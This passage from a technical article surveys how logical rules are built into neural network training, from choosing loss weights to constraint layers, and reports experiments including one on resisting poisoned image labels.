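| Fuzzy logic | 94.87 | 99.80 | 92.70 | 52.16 | 9.22 |

The percentages leave out images on which the verifier, Marabou, ran out of time. At the full limit of 0.4, it reached an answer for 356 images with the DL2 network and proved the rule for 73 of them. Given enough time, Marabou either proves a rule or finds an input that breaks it, so the other 283 images should each have a violation, although the search found none.

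For changes of up to 0.2, training with the rule still raised the share of images for which the verifier could prove the rule from under 1% to over 90%, counting only images on which it reached a verdict. But the proofs cover only small changes to particular test images, and the network was tiny because verification becomes too slow for large ones.

The choice of logic can affect how much a verifier is able to prove. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) designed a logic with smooth versions of minimum and maximum, so every part of a rule keeps a slope during training. They set λ to balance the slopes of the two losses. With this logic, the verifier proved that 46.0 per cent of handwritten digits and 23.2 per cent of clothing images complied with a rule that small changes to an image must not alter its classification.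 The figure was at most 10.4 per cent with DL2 and zero with the fuzzy logics.

A rule about confusing shoes with clothes was easier, with 97.4 per cent proved for the new logic and 31.0 per cent for DL2. The results for handwritten digits had a spread of 23.2 points around an average of 46.0, so a single training run could do much better or worse than that average.

### When the demonstrations break the rule

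The rules in *ROAD-R* agreed with the annotations. Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, studied rules that conflict with the training data. Their network learned to draw a path of 100 points by copying a demonstrator's curve. The rules used temporal logic, which includes terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one test, Avoid, the path must always stay at least 0.1 from a given point.

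The task loss was an imitation loss, the average squared distance from the demonstrator's path. The table gives averages over five runs, with λ = 1 except in the last row.

| Test | Imitation loss without the rule | Imitation loss with the rule | Rule loss without the rule | Rule loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a circle | 0.0047 | 0.0146 | 0.0789 | 0.0239 |
| Visit two points | 0.0052 | 0.0312 | 0.1238 | 0.0049 |
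| Stay low until far enough right | 0.0036 | 0.0158 | 0.0970 | 0.0207 |
| Three rules combined | 0.0044 | 0.0318 | 0.1612 | 0.0291 |
| Three rules combined, λ = 4 | 0.0055 | 0.0358 | 0.1611 | 0.0269 |

The rule loss fell by 70 to 96 per cent, while the imitation loss rose to between three and seven times its original value. The imitation loss rose because the curve being copied crosses the circle, so a path that stays outside the circle has to deviate from the curve. This extra error counts as a loss of accuracy if the user wanted an exact copy, but not if they wanted a safe path.

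The remaining rule loss also overstates any violation, because the method replaces the maximum violation with a smooth approximation to give every point on the path a slope. With the paper's settings, even a path that obeys the Avoid rule at all 100 points has a rule loss of at least 0.005 × ln 101, or about 0.023. The trained network's loss of 0.0239 is close to that minimum, and its path does avoid the circle.

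With all three rules and λ = 1, the path briefly entered the circle and missed its target point. Raising λ to 4 kept the path outside the circle and brought it closer to the target, but the imitation loss rose from 0.0318 to 0.0358. About a quarter of that rise may be chance, because the two sets of runs without rules differed by 0.0011.

Chevallier and Whyte used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that as the smoothing is reduced, their loss approaches zero exactly when the rule holds. This rules out mistakes in translating the rule, but it can't ensure that training reaches a path that satisfies the rule. In two of the five rows, the path still broke the rule slightly. The method also took up to several hours per test. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues rebuilt it in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal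 Logic* (2025) because it did not scale beyond simple examples.

### When an attacker has changed the labels

A conflict between rules and data can be useful if the data are wrong. In the bachelor's thesis *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Becerra Merodio tested whether rules could protect a network from poisoned training data. The network had to recognise 40 attributes, such as "male" and "no beard", in photographs of celebrities. The simulated attacker added a small square to a tenth of the training images and labelled them all "mustache". A network that learns this connection will label any face with the square "mustache".

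Most of the altered images kept other labels that conflict with "mustache". A woman's photograph might now be labelled "mustache", "no beard" and "not male", which breaks the rules "if mustache, then male" and "if mustache, then not no beard". Semantic loss therefore pushed the network away from predicting the false label.

With λ = 0.2 and all 50 rules, the attack succeeded on 68.13 per cent of images with the square, compared with 98.82 per cent for a network without rules. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to attributes that are present and absent, stayed at about 77 per cent. When the rules about moustaches were removed, the attack succeeded 99.47 per cent of the time. Using only the four rules about moustaches didn't help either at this λ, perhaps because the program adds up the losses of all rules, so fewer rules have less effect on training.

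A higher λ gave more protection at a price.

| Rules | λ | Attack success (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.1 | 99.86 | 77.56 |
| All 50 | 2 | 9.40 | 63.15 |
| Four about moustaches | 0.1 | 99.27 | 78.21 |
| Four about moustaches | 2 | 41.91 | 73.09 |

Since guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, the network with all 50 rules lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Becerra Merodio attributes this to the network fitting the rules too closely. The rules themselves may also contribute, because they came from correlations between attributes and some are false for many people, such as the rule that anyone who wears lipstick also wears heavy makeup. Raising λ strengthens these rules along with the ones that oppose the attack. This could explain why the four rules about moustaches lowered balanced accuracy by only 5 points, while the full set lowered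 it by 14.

The lower attack rate may also overstate the protection. The rate would fall if the network stopped reporting moustaches, including real ones. Balanced accuracy would hardly change, because only about 4 per cent of the photographs show a moustache and it is just one of 40 attributes. Each setting was trained only once, and the attack success rate was still fluctuating when training ended. The difference between 99.86 and 9.40 per cent is probably too large to be chance, but the 68.13 per cent at λ = 0.2 is less certain. With squares of other sizes and in other positions, the same network's attack rate was as high as 78.23 per cent.

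## Why more weight on the rule eventually does harm

In the poisoned-photograph experiment, raising λ to 2 roughly halved the network's advantage over guessing. Some of the rules in that experiment were false for many people, but a high λ can do harm even when the rule is always true, because the network with the lowest total loss may not be the most accurate one, and training may not reach the lowest total loss.

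### How far the weight can pull training off course

Wang and colleagues put a limit on the loss of accuracy. Their result uses five quantities:

- R(f), the risk of a network f, is the average probability that f gives to wrong answers.
- V(f), its violation, is the average probability that f gives to answers the rule forbids.
- f₀ is the network with the lowest risk among all those that training could produce.
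- f∞ is the network with the lowest violation.
- f_λ is the network with the lowest R(f) + λV(f).

Wang and colleagues prove that, for any rule and any λ,

R(f₀) ≤ R(f_λ) ≤ R(f₀) + λ(V(f₀) − V(f∞))

Since f_λ minimizes R + λV, R(f_λ) + λV(f_λ) is at most R(f₀) + λV(f₀). No network violates the rule less than f∞, so the inequality still holds if V(f∞) replaces V(f_λ) on the left. Moving λV(f∞) to the right gives the result, R(f_λ) ≤ R(f₀) + λ(V(f₀) − V(f∞)).

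Suppose the most accurate network, f₀, gives forbidden answers an average probability of 0.04, and the lowest achievable average is 0.01. With a rule weight of λ = 2, the rule can add at most 2 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.06 to the risk. If f₀ gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.90, then f_λ, the network trained with that weight, gives it at least 0.84 on average.

The 0.06 is an upper bound, and the actual harm may be zero. It is zero if the most accurate network also violates the rule least, because V(f₀) and V(f∞) are then equal. A large network comes close to meeting this condition when the rule is true, because a network that is nearly always right rarely gives a forbidden answer.

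However, a true rule doesn't guarantee it. Wang and colleagues show that the bound can be reached even when the rule is true, using an example with a single input and a choice between two networks. The numbers below are based on the same idea.

| Network | Correct answer | Wrong but allowed | Forbidden | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
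| B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

At λ = 1, training selects A. At λ = 2, it selects B, which lowers the probability of the forbidden answer by 0.03 but raises that of a wrong answer the rule allows by 0.08. A network that moved the 0.03 to the correct answer instead would have a lower loss than both at any λ. The bias therefore comes from limits on what the network can represent, and smaller networks are more limited.

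The actual increase in risk also has a limit that the formula doesn't include. Comparing f_λ with f∞ in the same way gives R(f_λ) ≤ R(f∞). If A and B are the only candidates, no λ can raise the risk above B's 0.15, although the formula would allow 0.40 at λ = 10. Comparing the totals at two values of λ also shows that the violation of f_λ never increases as λ increases.

The rise in danger at very high λ in the 2018 driving study therefore looks more like a training failure than a result of trading accuracy for compliance with the rule. The comparison is inexact because λ in that study also multiplied a steering term, and the researchers tested the network on frames it had not trained on.

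### What the larger weight gains

A larger λ also rules out more networks. If u is an upper limit on the lowest achievable violation, Wang and colleagues show that

V(f_λ) ≤ 1/λ + u

This follows from comparing f_λ with f∞ again, because no network's risk exceeds 1. With u = 0.01, a weight of 2 excludes every network whose violation is above 0.51. A weight of 10 lowers the cap to 0.11, and a weight of 100 lowers it to 0.02. u can be almost zero if the candidates include a network that has learned only the rule and divides its probability equally among the allowed answers.

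With fewer candidate networks to choose from, training is less likely to pick one that fits the training examples by accident. The usual measure of this risk is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best candidate's scores can match random plus and minus signs. A set of networks that can match random signs can also match accidents in the data. The complexity falls as the number of examples grows.

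The full error bound combines the gain and the cost. With probability at least 1 − 6δ,

R(f̂_λ) ≤ R(f₀) + λ(V(f₀) − V(f∞)) + C_L + λC_U + 2√(ln(2/δ) / 2m_L) + 2λ√(ln(2/δ) / 2m_U)

Here f̂_λ is the network with the lowest total loss on the actual data, with m_L labelled examples for the task loss and m_U unlabelled ones for the rule loss. C_L and C_U are the complexities, at sample sizes m_L and m_U, of the set of networks whose rule violation is below the cap. The cap is 1/λ + u plus an allowance for estimating violations from a finite sample.

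Raising λ helps by shrinking the set, which lowers C_L, but it also raises the bias and multiplies both terms that depend on unlabelled data. With 10,000 unlabelled images and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.07 at λ = 2 and 0.33 at λ = 10. A high λ therefore needs many unlabelled images, or the network will fit chance features of the rule loss.

The paper calculates the gain for one simple case, a linear classifier with c classes and a rule that excludes one of them. Without the rule, the complexity bound for m examples is √(c/m). With it, the bound is the average of √(c/m) and √((c − s)/m), where s depends on the mean and spread of the inputs and is at most 1. For ten classes, the rule lowers the bound by at most 2.6 per cent. The result also requires a violation cap below 1/12, which the formula above guarantees only if λ is greater than 12. With the earlier violations of 0.04 and 0.01,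 the bias could then be as high as 0.36.

Bounds of this kind are usually loose, so these figures show the direction of each effect better than its size. A rule that excludes one class in ten is also weak, and Wang and colleagues note that the benefit is greater when few networks come close to the lowest violation. More labelled examples shrink the complexity term but not the bias. That fits the image experiments, where the rule's large gains with 100 labels disappeared once every image was labelled.

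Earlier theory, such as Balcan and Blum's work from 2005, avoided the trade-off by assuming that the most accurate network never breaks the rule. Training can then discard every network that breaks it on the unlabelled data, which amounts to an infinite λ, and lose no accuracy. Without that assumption the trade-off returns, though correcting the predictions after training can sometimes recover part of the lost accuracy.

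All of this concerns the network with the lowest loss. It leaves open whether training can find that network, and whether some λ gives the desired balance between accuracy and compliance.

### A problem that no fixed weight solves

In some problems, every value of λ gives a bad answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against fixed weights for requirements that a system must meet. Their example has one unknown, x, between 0 and π/2, and the task is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below ε. In a network, cos x would be the task loss and sin x the amount of violation.

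As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the answer is the largest x that the limit allows, which is 0.524 for ε = 0.5. Adding the two with a fixed weight λ gives cos x + λ sin x.

| x | cos x | sin x | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 0.577 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.524 (correct) | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1.116 | 1.155 | 1.866 |
| 1.571 (π/2) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.577 | 2 |

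For any weight λ below 1, the total is lowest at π/2, which violates the limit. For any λ above 1, it is lowest at 0, where there is no violation but the task loss is at its maximum. At λ = 1, the total is equally low at both ends. No λ makes the total lowest at the correct answer, because the total forms a hump between the two ends. At λ = 0.577, the weight that standard theory gives for this problem, the slope is zero at the correct answer because that point is the top of the hump.

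A graph of task loss against violation shows why. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line towards the origin, at an angle set by λ, until it touches the last achievable point. The line can reach only points where the curve bulges towards the origin. In this example the curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so the line touches only its ends. A suitable λ exists when the task loss and the constraint are both convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. But neural network losses are rarely convex, and a user can't check the shape of the curve near the permitted level without first solving the problem.

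The example depends on penalising all of sin x, including the part the limit permits. If the rule loss were instead max(sin x − 0.5, 0), which is zero whenever x respects the limit, any λ above about 1.73 would make the correct answer the lowest point. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties of this kind from their criticism. DL2's loss for "x ≤ y" has this form, but semantic loss and the forbidden probability don't, because they keep penalising the network until the violation reaches zero.

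The failure therefore matters most for rules that some outputs are allowed to break. If ε were 0, every λ above 1 would give the right answer. When a rule has exceptions, the network must allow a few violations, but it can end up with far too many or none.

### When a true rule stops a network from learning

Even when the lowest total loss is in the right place, a high λ can make it very slow to reach. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. The labels require a = 1, with a task loss of (a − 1)², and the rule requires a = b, with a rule loss of (a − b)². Setting both weights to 1 makes both losses zero, so the labels and the rule don't conflict.

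But gradient descent overshoots on the rule loss unless its steps are small, and the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to 1/λ when λ is large. Once a and b are nearly equal, they have to move towards 1 together, in steps no larger than that. With steps of half that limit, halving the remaining error takes about 4 updates at λ = 1, about 280 at λ = 100 and about 28,000 at λ = 10,000. Many training programs adjust the step for each weight separately, so the figures would differ in a real network, but the difficulty is similar.

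Lavery, Cochrane and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks*, encountered it in a model of spreading cells. One network learns the density of cells at each place and time. A second learns how the rate of diffusion, or spreading, depends on that density. The loss compares the density with the data, checks both networks against the diffusion equation and penalises departures from two rules:

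- the diffusion rate stays within set limits, with a maximum of 0.10 mm² per day
- the diffusion rate never falls as density rises

The researchers generated the data with a constant diffusion rate, so both rules were true. They first gave each rule a weight of 10,000 to enforce it strictly. The density network then failed to fit the data, and the learned diffusion rate stayed near 0.10 throughout training. With both weights at zero, the loss fell by several orders of magnitude, and the diffusion rate dropped quickly to about 0.04 before settling.

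The limit on the rate was redundant because the diffusion network started close to the maximum and moved below it without any penalty, so Lavery and colleagues dropped the limit. They did not test a heavy weight on the limit alone, so it is uncertain how much it contributed to the harm. Without the limit, a weight of 10,000 on the other rule still slowed training, but the network eventually learned the data.

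The team could not handle the second rule the same way as the first, because without a penalty, the smaller of two density networks led to a diffusion rate that decreased as density increased. They tried four weights for this penalty.

| Weight on "never falls" | Fit to the data during training | Rule during training, smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Improved steadily | Broken at times |
| 1,000 | Improved steadily | Broken at times, sometimes near the end |
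| 10,000 | Stalled at first | Broken at times, sometimes near the end |
| 1,000,000 | Stalled at first | Reached quickly and kept |

The highest weight gave the most accurate diffusion rates for both network sizes, even though it brought back the stall. In the same experiment, one rule was better left out and another gave its best result at a weight 100 times larger than the weight that had first caused trouble, so a single λ could not have suited both.

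At every weight, the saved version of the network obeyed the second rule, and the final diffusion rates were similar, especially for the larger network. The researchers therefore chose a weight of 10 and checked afterwards that the rule held. The other options they list are to train longer with a heavy weight or to change the weight during training.

A separate test varied the weight on the diffusion equation, which enters the loss in the same way as a logical rule, although it is not one. With weights of 1, 2 and 10, the network fit the data about equally well after about 500 passes through the training set. With a weight of 100, it took more than 1,000 passes to reach a similar fit, and the learned diffusion rate needed about 4,000 more passes than at low weights to begin to settle. That rate was also the least accurate of the four. The network overestimated the density where there were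 few cells and underestimated diffusion in the same places.

By the end, the losses at a weight of 100 were comparable to those at other weights, so someone looking only at the losses could have missed the error. Lavery and colleagues conclude that strong enforcement helps most once the network has fitted the data well. These results come from simulations, and the detailed comparison of the learned rates uses one of three random divisions of the data. Still, they show that a heavy weight can do harm even when the constraints are true and the networks can satisfy them, conditions under which the statistical bias should be close to zero.

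### Changing the weight during training

If the harm comes early, a simple response is to start with a low λ and raise it during training. In the driving-video experiments with few labels, all three fuzzy losses similarly worked better when the researchers added them after ordinary training.

*ANDRE* (2026), a system that learns logical rules from examples, changes several weights during training. Two of them control penalties on the form of the learned rules, and they rise quadratically so that the penalties are not too heavy at the start. A weight that rises quadratically from zero reaches 6 per cent of its final value after a quarter of the training and 25 per cent after half. Another weight, which encourages the system to try different rules, falls during training because trying different rules is more useful early on. The user of a schedule must still choose the final weight and the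 speed of the change, and Lavery and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the problem.

Another approach sets λ from the slopes of the two losses. Flinkow and colleagues used it for the logic they introduced in 2026, making λ proportional to the size of the task loss's slope divided by that of the rule loss's slope. If the slopes have sizes 0.2 and 4, a weight of 0.05 makes their contributions equal. This removes the effect of units and prevents either loss from dominating the other. But it controls only the relative influence of the two losses, so the resulting violation rate could be 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

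Without such a method, the user has to find λ by trial and error. Flinkow and colleagues needed more than 300 training runs to choose λ for their 2023 comparison of logics, and they say this search takes a great deal of computation and is not feasible for real applications. On clothing images, the λ of 4 they selected for the Łukasiewicz version raised compliance from 84.31 to 97.28 per cent but lowered accuracy from 77.55 to 64.64 per cent.

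*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) also criticizes the weighted sum for its sensitivity to the weights, and replaces it with a kind of game between accuracy and compliance. Training improves both at first, then trades one against the other until neither can improve without making the other worse. This balance point may not exist, and even if it does, violations may still exceed a given limit.

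### Stating the permitted violation instead of the weight

Ramirez and colleagues recommend that the user choose the permitted violation and let training work out the weight. The method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on a constraint that changes until the constraint holds. It works as follows:

1. The user states a permitted level ε, such as an average forbidden probability of 0.01.
2. Training starts with λ = 0, so at first only the task loss counts.
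3. After each update of the network, the program measures the violation V and changes the weight to λ + η(V − ε), or to 0 if that is negative. The number η sets how fast the weight changes.
4. The network takes an ordinary gradient step on task loss + λ(V − ε), and the program returns to step 3.

With η = 5, a permitted violation of 0.01 and an actual violation of 0.04, λ rises by 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 at each update. If the violation later falls to 0.006, λ drops by 0.02 at each update, which gives accuracy more relative weight in training again. λ stops changing when the violation equals the permitted level, or when λ is zero and the violation is below that level. Setting η to 0 gives ordinary training with a fixed weight.

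The user still has to choose η, but it mainly affects how quickly the weight settles, while a fixed λ determines which compromise the network reaches. If the weight never stops growing, it often means that no network of this kind can meet the limit.

The limit ε can also be set too low. If correct answers break the rule in a tenth of cases, a perfect network has a violation of 0.10, and any lower limit forces it to make mistakes. If the limit is exactly zero, λ can only rise, because a network with a softmax output always gives forbidden answers some probability and so always exceeds the limit. Training may then end up with the very large weights that the method was supposed to avoid.

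*Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) set out a general framework for training networks with Lagrange multipliers, but the method already had a mixed record. According to *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), a simple penalty on the square of the violation had clearly outperformed Lagrangian training in dividing images into regions. One cause was instability, since a multiplier could stay positive and keep affecting training after the network had satisfied its constraint. A later version used one multiplier for each kind of constraint instead of one for each constraint on each image.

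The simple method also fails on the cosine problem. Depending on ε, x either swings around the answer or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues fix this by making λ respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total, which damps the swings. The method then found the correct x at all eight levels they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damped version is mathematically equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared violation, which turns the top of the hump into a low point. Unlike the fixed-weight penalty, this one is centred on the permitted level.

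### Seven training runs against one

Ramirez and colleagues compare the two approaches on handwritten digits. They required that at most half of the network's connections remain active. This is a limit on size, not a logical rule, but the problem of choosing λ is the same. They began with one value of λ that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried the geometric mean of the two closest values on either side of the target.

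| Training run | λ | Connections active (%) | Accuracy on training images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 | 99.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 | 99.97 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1 | 99.96 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 | 100.00 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 | 99.99 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 | 99.99 |

The search took seven complete training runs to come within one percentage point of the target. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that a Lagrangian method can reach the target in one run. The method's extra calculations lengthened a run by less than 2 per cent, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes.

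The saving is real if the network must have close to 50 per cent of its connections active. Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting the limit harms performance, but their figures don't show it. The second run met the requirement with only 25.3 per cent active, and it was as accurate as the first. Accuracy on new images might have suffered, but they report it only for the training images. A user who needed at most half the connections active could have stopped after two runs.

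A second test shows the harm of missing the target more clearly. A simple linear model had to separate 400 points into two classes. A rule required the average probability it gave to the first class to be at least 70 per cent, but only half the points belong to that class, so the rule conflicts with the labels. To satisfy the rule, a model that gave every answer with certainty would have to get at least a fifth of them wrong.

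| Method | λ | Average probability of first class (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.1 | 50.2 | 99.75 |
| Fixed weight | 1 | 54.2 | 99.50 |
| Fixed weight | 2.15 | 75.0 | 74.00 |
| Fixed weight | 4.6 | 88.9 | 50.25 |
| Fixed weight | 10 | 95.0 | 50.00 |
| Lagrangian | settled at 1.83 | 70.0 | 84.25 |

The researchers tried 20 fixed weights (λ) between 0 and 100, and none came within a percentage point of the 70% target. Up to λ = 1, the rule had little effect on the model. At 2.15 the model overshot the target and its accuracy was ten points below the Lagrangian result, and from 4.6 upwards it was no more accurate than a coin toss. When they used the same 20 numbers for η, the rate at which λ changes, 15 reached the target. The five smallest failed because λ grew too slowly, or not at all, in the time available.

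The paper acknowledges that a finer search might find a fixed weight between 1 and 2.15 that works. The Lagrangian method's final multiplier, 1.83, is an obvious candidate, but the user would have to run that method first to find it. The range of useful weights is narrow here, and a small error in λ can move the model from ignoring the rule to failing to fit the labels.

### Objections to constraints

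Ramirez and colleagues discuss several reasons to keep a fixed weight. Some rules are only preferences, so a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable would be artificial. "Similar classes should have similar probabilities" is probably a preference, whereas "never red and green at once" is a requirement. Fixed weights are also simple to program, and moderate tuning often gives good enough results.

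They answer that "good enough" is the wrong standard for a requirement. Lowering λ relaxes the rule but looks like routine tuning. If the team instead raises the permitted violation from 1 to 3 per cent, anyone who reads the specification can see the change and object. This argument is about accountability and holds even where a fixed weight would have produced the same network.

Another objection is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Programs usually estimate violations from small batches of examples, so the estimates are noisy and the weight λ fluctuates with them. It may swing or grow without limit, and the damping that prevents this adds more settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues accept that these methods don't yet work reliably without adjustment, but reply that training with a fixed weight involves the same noisy, non-convex losses and makes the difficulty one of choosing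 λ.

The most important objection for safety is that a network that stays within the limit on its training data may still exceed it on new data. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes this in networks trained to solve constrained planning problems. Lagrangian training reduced violations, sometimes substantially, but the networks almost always violated some constraints on new problems. Many of those constraints are equations that the outputs must satisfy exactly, so a small prediction error can violate one.

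Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed weight gives no better guarantee. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers fixed weights, but a user who needs the limit to hold after training still has no guarantee that it will. In the 70 per cent test, they measured the average probability only on the training points, so a model that met the limit there might still fail to meet it on new ones.

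## Building the rule into the output

A hard constraint holds on new data as well as the training data because the final calculation cannot produce an output that breaks the rule, though an output that follows the rule can still be wrong.

The most direct method is conditioning, which removes the forbidden combinations and rescales the rest to sum to 1. For the traffic light with 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, the combinations that "not both" allows have a total probability of 0.52. Dividing by 0.52 raises red alone from 0.32 to about 0.62 and green alone from 0.12 to about 0.23. These are the corrected probabilities of the two lights.

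If the light is red, the correction makes the fully correct answer more likely but lowers the probability of the label "red" from 0.8 to 0.62. A car that brakes only when this probability exceeds 0.7 would brake without the correction but not with it.

Applying a threshold to each output separately can also break the guarantee. Suppose the rule is "exactly one of red, amber and green", and conditioning gives the three colours probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A system that reports only colours above a threshold of 0.5 reports none, which breaks the rule. The guarantee holds if the system reports the most likely combination instead.

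### MultiplexNet

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a layer for rules made of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". A solver first rewrites the rule as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The layer has one branch for each alternative, and each branch transforms the network's raw output to satisfy that alternative.

The transformations use the function g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. For the rule "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2", one branch outputs 2 + g(x) and the other outputs −2 − g(−x). The network learns a probability for each branch as it trains.

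For the traffic light, a positive score means a probability above 0.5, so "not both" can be written as "red's score is at most 0, or green's score is at most 0". The branch that turns green off replaces green's score s with −g(−s), which lowers green's probability from 0.6 to 0.375 and leaves red's at 0.8. The other branch lowers red's probability to 0.44 and leaves green's at 0.6.

Hoernle and colleagues tested the layer on CIFAR-100, a set of images whose 100 classes form 20 groups, such as trees. The rule required the network to give one group a high probability, for example at least 95 per cent.

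| Method | Correct class (%) | Correct group (%) | Rule holds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.0 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| DL2 loss | 75.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| Network designed to predict the group first | 71.2 | 84.7 | 100 |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4 | 85.4 | 100 |

The layer lowered class accuracy by 0.6 points and raised group accuracy by 1.4 points. However, the rule forces high confidence on every image, including the 14.6 per cent that the network put in the wrong group, so a user could no longer rely on low confidence to find doubtful cases.

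In another test, the network was trained with the rule and no labels. Each example contained four handwritten digits, two to be added and two that formed their sum, and the layer had a branch for each of the 100 possible additions. The network identified 97.5 per cent of the digits correctly, but that figure averages only the five runs with the lowest loss on separate data. Hoernle and colleagues selected runs this way because the results depended heavily on the starting weights.

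The number of branches limits the method. The driving dataset ROAD-R has 214 rules of the form "not both", each with two alternatives. Multiplying them out gives 2²¹⁴ branches, or about 10⁶⁴, before any simplification.

### Coherent-by-construction networks

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) avoids this growth by accepting a narrower kind of rule: "if these labels are present and those are absent, then this label is present". In one of its examples, a medical image that shows the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, must show the lower part.

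The coherent-by-construction network (CCN) assigns each rule the lowest value among its conditions. A condition's value is the network's output for that label, or 1 minus the output if the rule requires the label to be absent. Each label then takes the highest of its own output and the values of the rules that imply it. For example, if the rule is "if red, then traffic light" and the outputs are 0.8 for "red" and 0.3 for "traffic light", CCN raises "traffic light" to 0.8.

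Because the layer only adds labels, it cannot enforce "not both", which requires removing one. It also excludes sets of rules that form a circle through a "not", such as "if not A, then B" together with "if not B, then A". If the network predicts neither label, adding either one satisfies both rules, so the rules don't determine which to add. For all other sets of rules, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that the layer adds the single smallest supported set of labels that satisfies them.

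Adding the layer during training can cause the network to learn the wrong label. Suppose an image shows a traffic light that is not red, and the network gives 0.3 to "red" and 0.1 to "traffic light". The layer raises "traffic light" to 0.3 by copying the value for "red". Ordinary cross-entropy on the corrected output then has a slope of −1.9 for "red", so training raises "red", and a slope of 0 for the network's own "traffic light" output. CCN uses a modified loss that counts a rule's increase to a correct label only if the rule's conditions are true in the labelled example. The slopes become 1.4 for "red" and −10 for "traffic light", so training lowers "red" and raises "traffic light".

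CCN beat the earlier methods on 17 of 20 datasets with hierarchies of categories, mostly gene functions. A comparison on eight of these datasets separates the effect of the layer from that of the loss. All three versions below satisfy every rule. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Layer added after ordinary training | 0.244 |
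| Layer present in training, ordinary loss | 0.242 |
| Layer present in training, modified loss | 0.264 |

Every version gave the same guarantee, so the gain came from the modified loss. The gain was much smaller on 16 other datasets, where an algorithm had extracted more general rules from the data. On those datasets, the full method raised average precision by about 0.003 over adding the layer afterwards.

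### PiShield and the order of correction

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) introduces a software package that adds such layers to any network. The package accepts either logical clauses, including "not both", or linear inequalities, such as "the highest haemoglobin reading is at least the lowest". Users can train a network with the layer or attach it to a finished model whose internals they cannot change.

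For clauses, PiShield builds on CCN+, an extension of CCN that can lower outputs as well as raise them. CCN+ corrects the outputs in a fixed order, keeping each within the range that the earlier ones allow. Under CCN's arithmetic, a "not both" rule for two lights limits the second light's output to at most 1 minus the first's, so which light the system reports depends on the order.

| Correction of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green | Red | Green | Reported at a threshold of 0.5 |
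|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.62 | 0.23 | Red |
| MultiplexNet, branch that turns green off | 0.80 | 0.38 | Red |
| MultiplexNet, branch that turns red off | 0.44 | 0.60 | Green |
| Fixed order, red first | 0.80 | 0.20 | Red |
| Fixed order, green first | 0.40 | 0.60 | Green |

Every row obeys the rule, but if the light is red, two of them turn an output that included the right answer into one that could send a car through the junction. A designer who uses a fixed order should therefore start with the labels that matter most for safety, or that the network recognises most reliably.

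Stoian and colleagues report that training with the layer raised the average score from 0.225 to 0.241 on gene functions and from 0.288 to 0.303 on *ROAD-R*. For networks that generate artificial data tables, a measure of the tables' usefulness rose from 0.430 to 0.458. The 1.5-point gain on *ROAD-R* is larger than the change from correcting finished networks, which was less than half a point, but the two experiments had different baseline scores.

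Results on the artificial tasks of Buleshnyi and colleagues are less encouraging. CCN+ raised accuracy by 1.02 per cent with two logical clauses per output and by 0.02 per cent with three, and lowered it by 1.58 per cent with four, but chance could explain any of these differences. Using an exact solver to choose the nearest allowed answer improved accuracy in all three cases.

The contrast was sharper for numerical outputs. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which moves each number in turn to its nearest permitted limit, increased the average error by 0.381 with two clauses per output, while the exact solver reduced it by 0.031. With more than two clauses, the layer's preparation step ran out of time. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect that the layer loses accuracy because it corrects one output at a time. The exact solver avoids this but must solve an optimisation problem for each prediction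 that breaks the rule.

### Layers from 2025 and 2026

Some newer layers accept more kinds of rule. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends semantic probabilistic layers, which perform conditioning with compiled circuits, to rules that combine labels with continuous quantities. An example is "if the light is red, the car's speed at the stop line is zero". *DisjunctiveNet* instead makes the output the solution of an optimisation problem and proves that this output satisfies the rules exactly.

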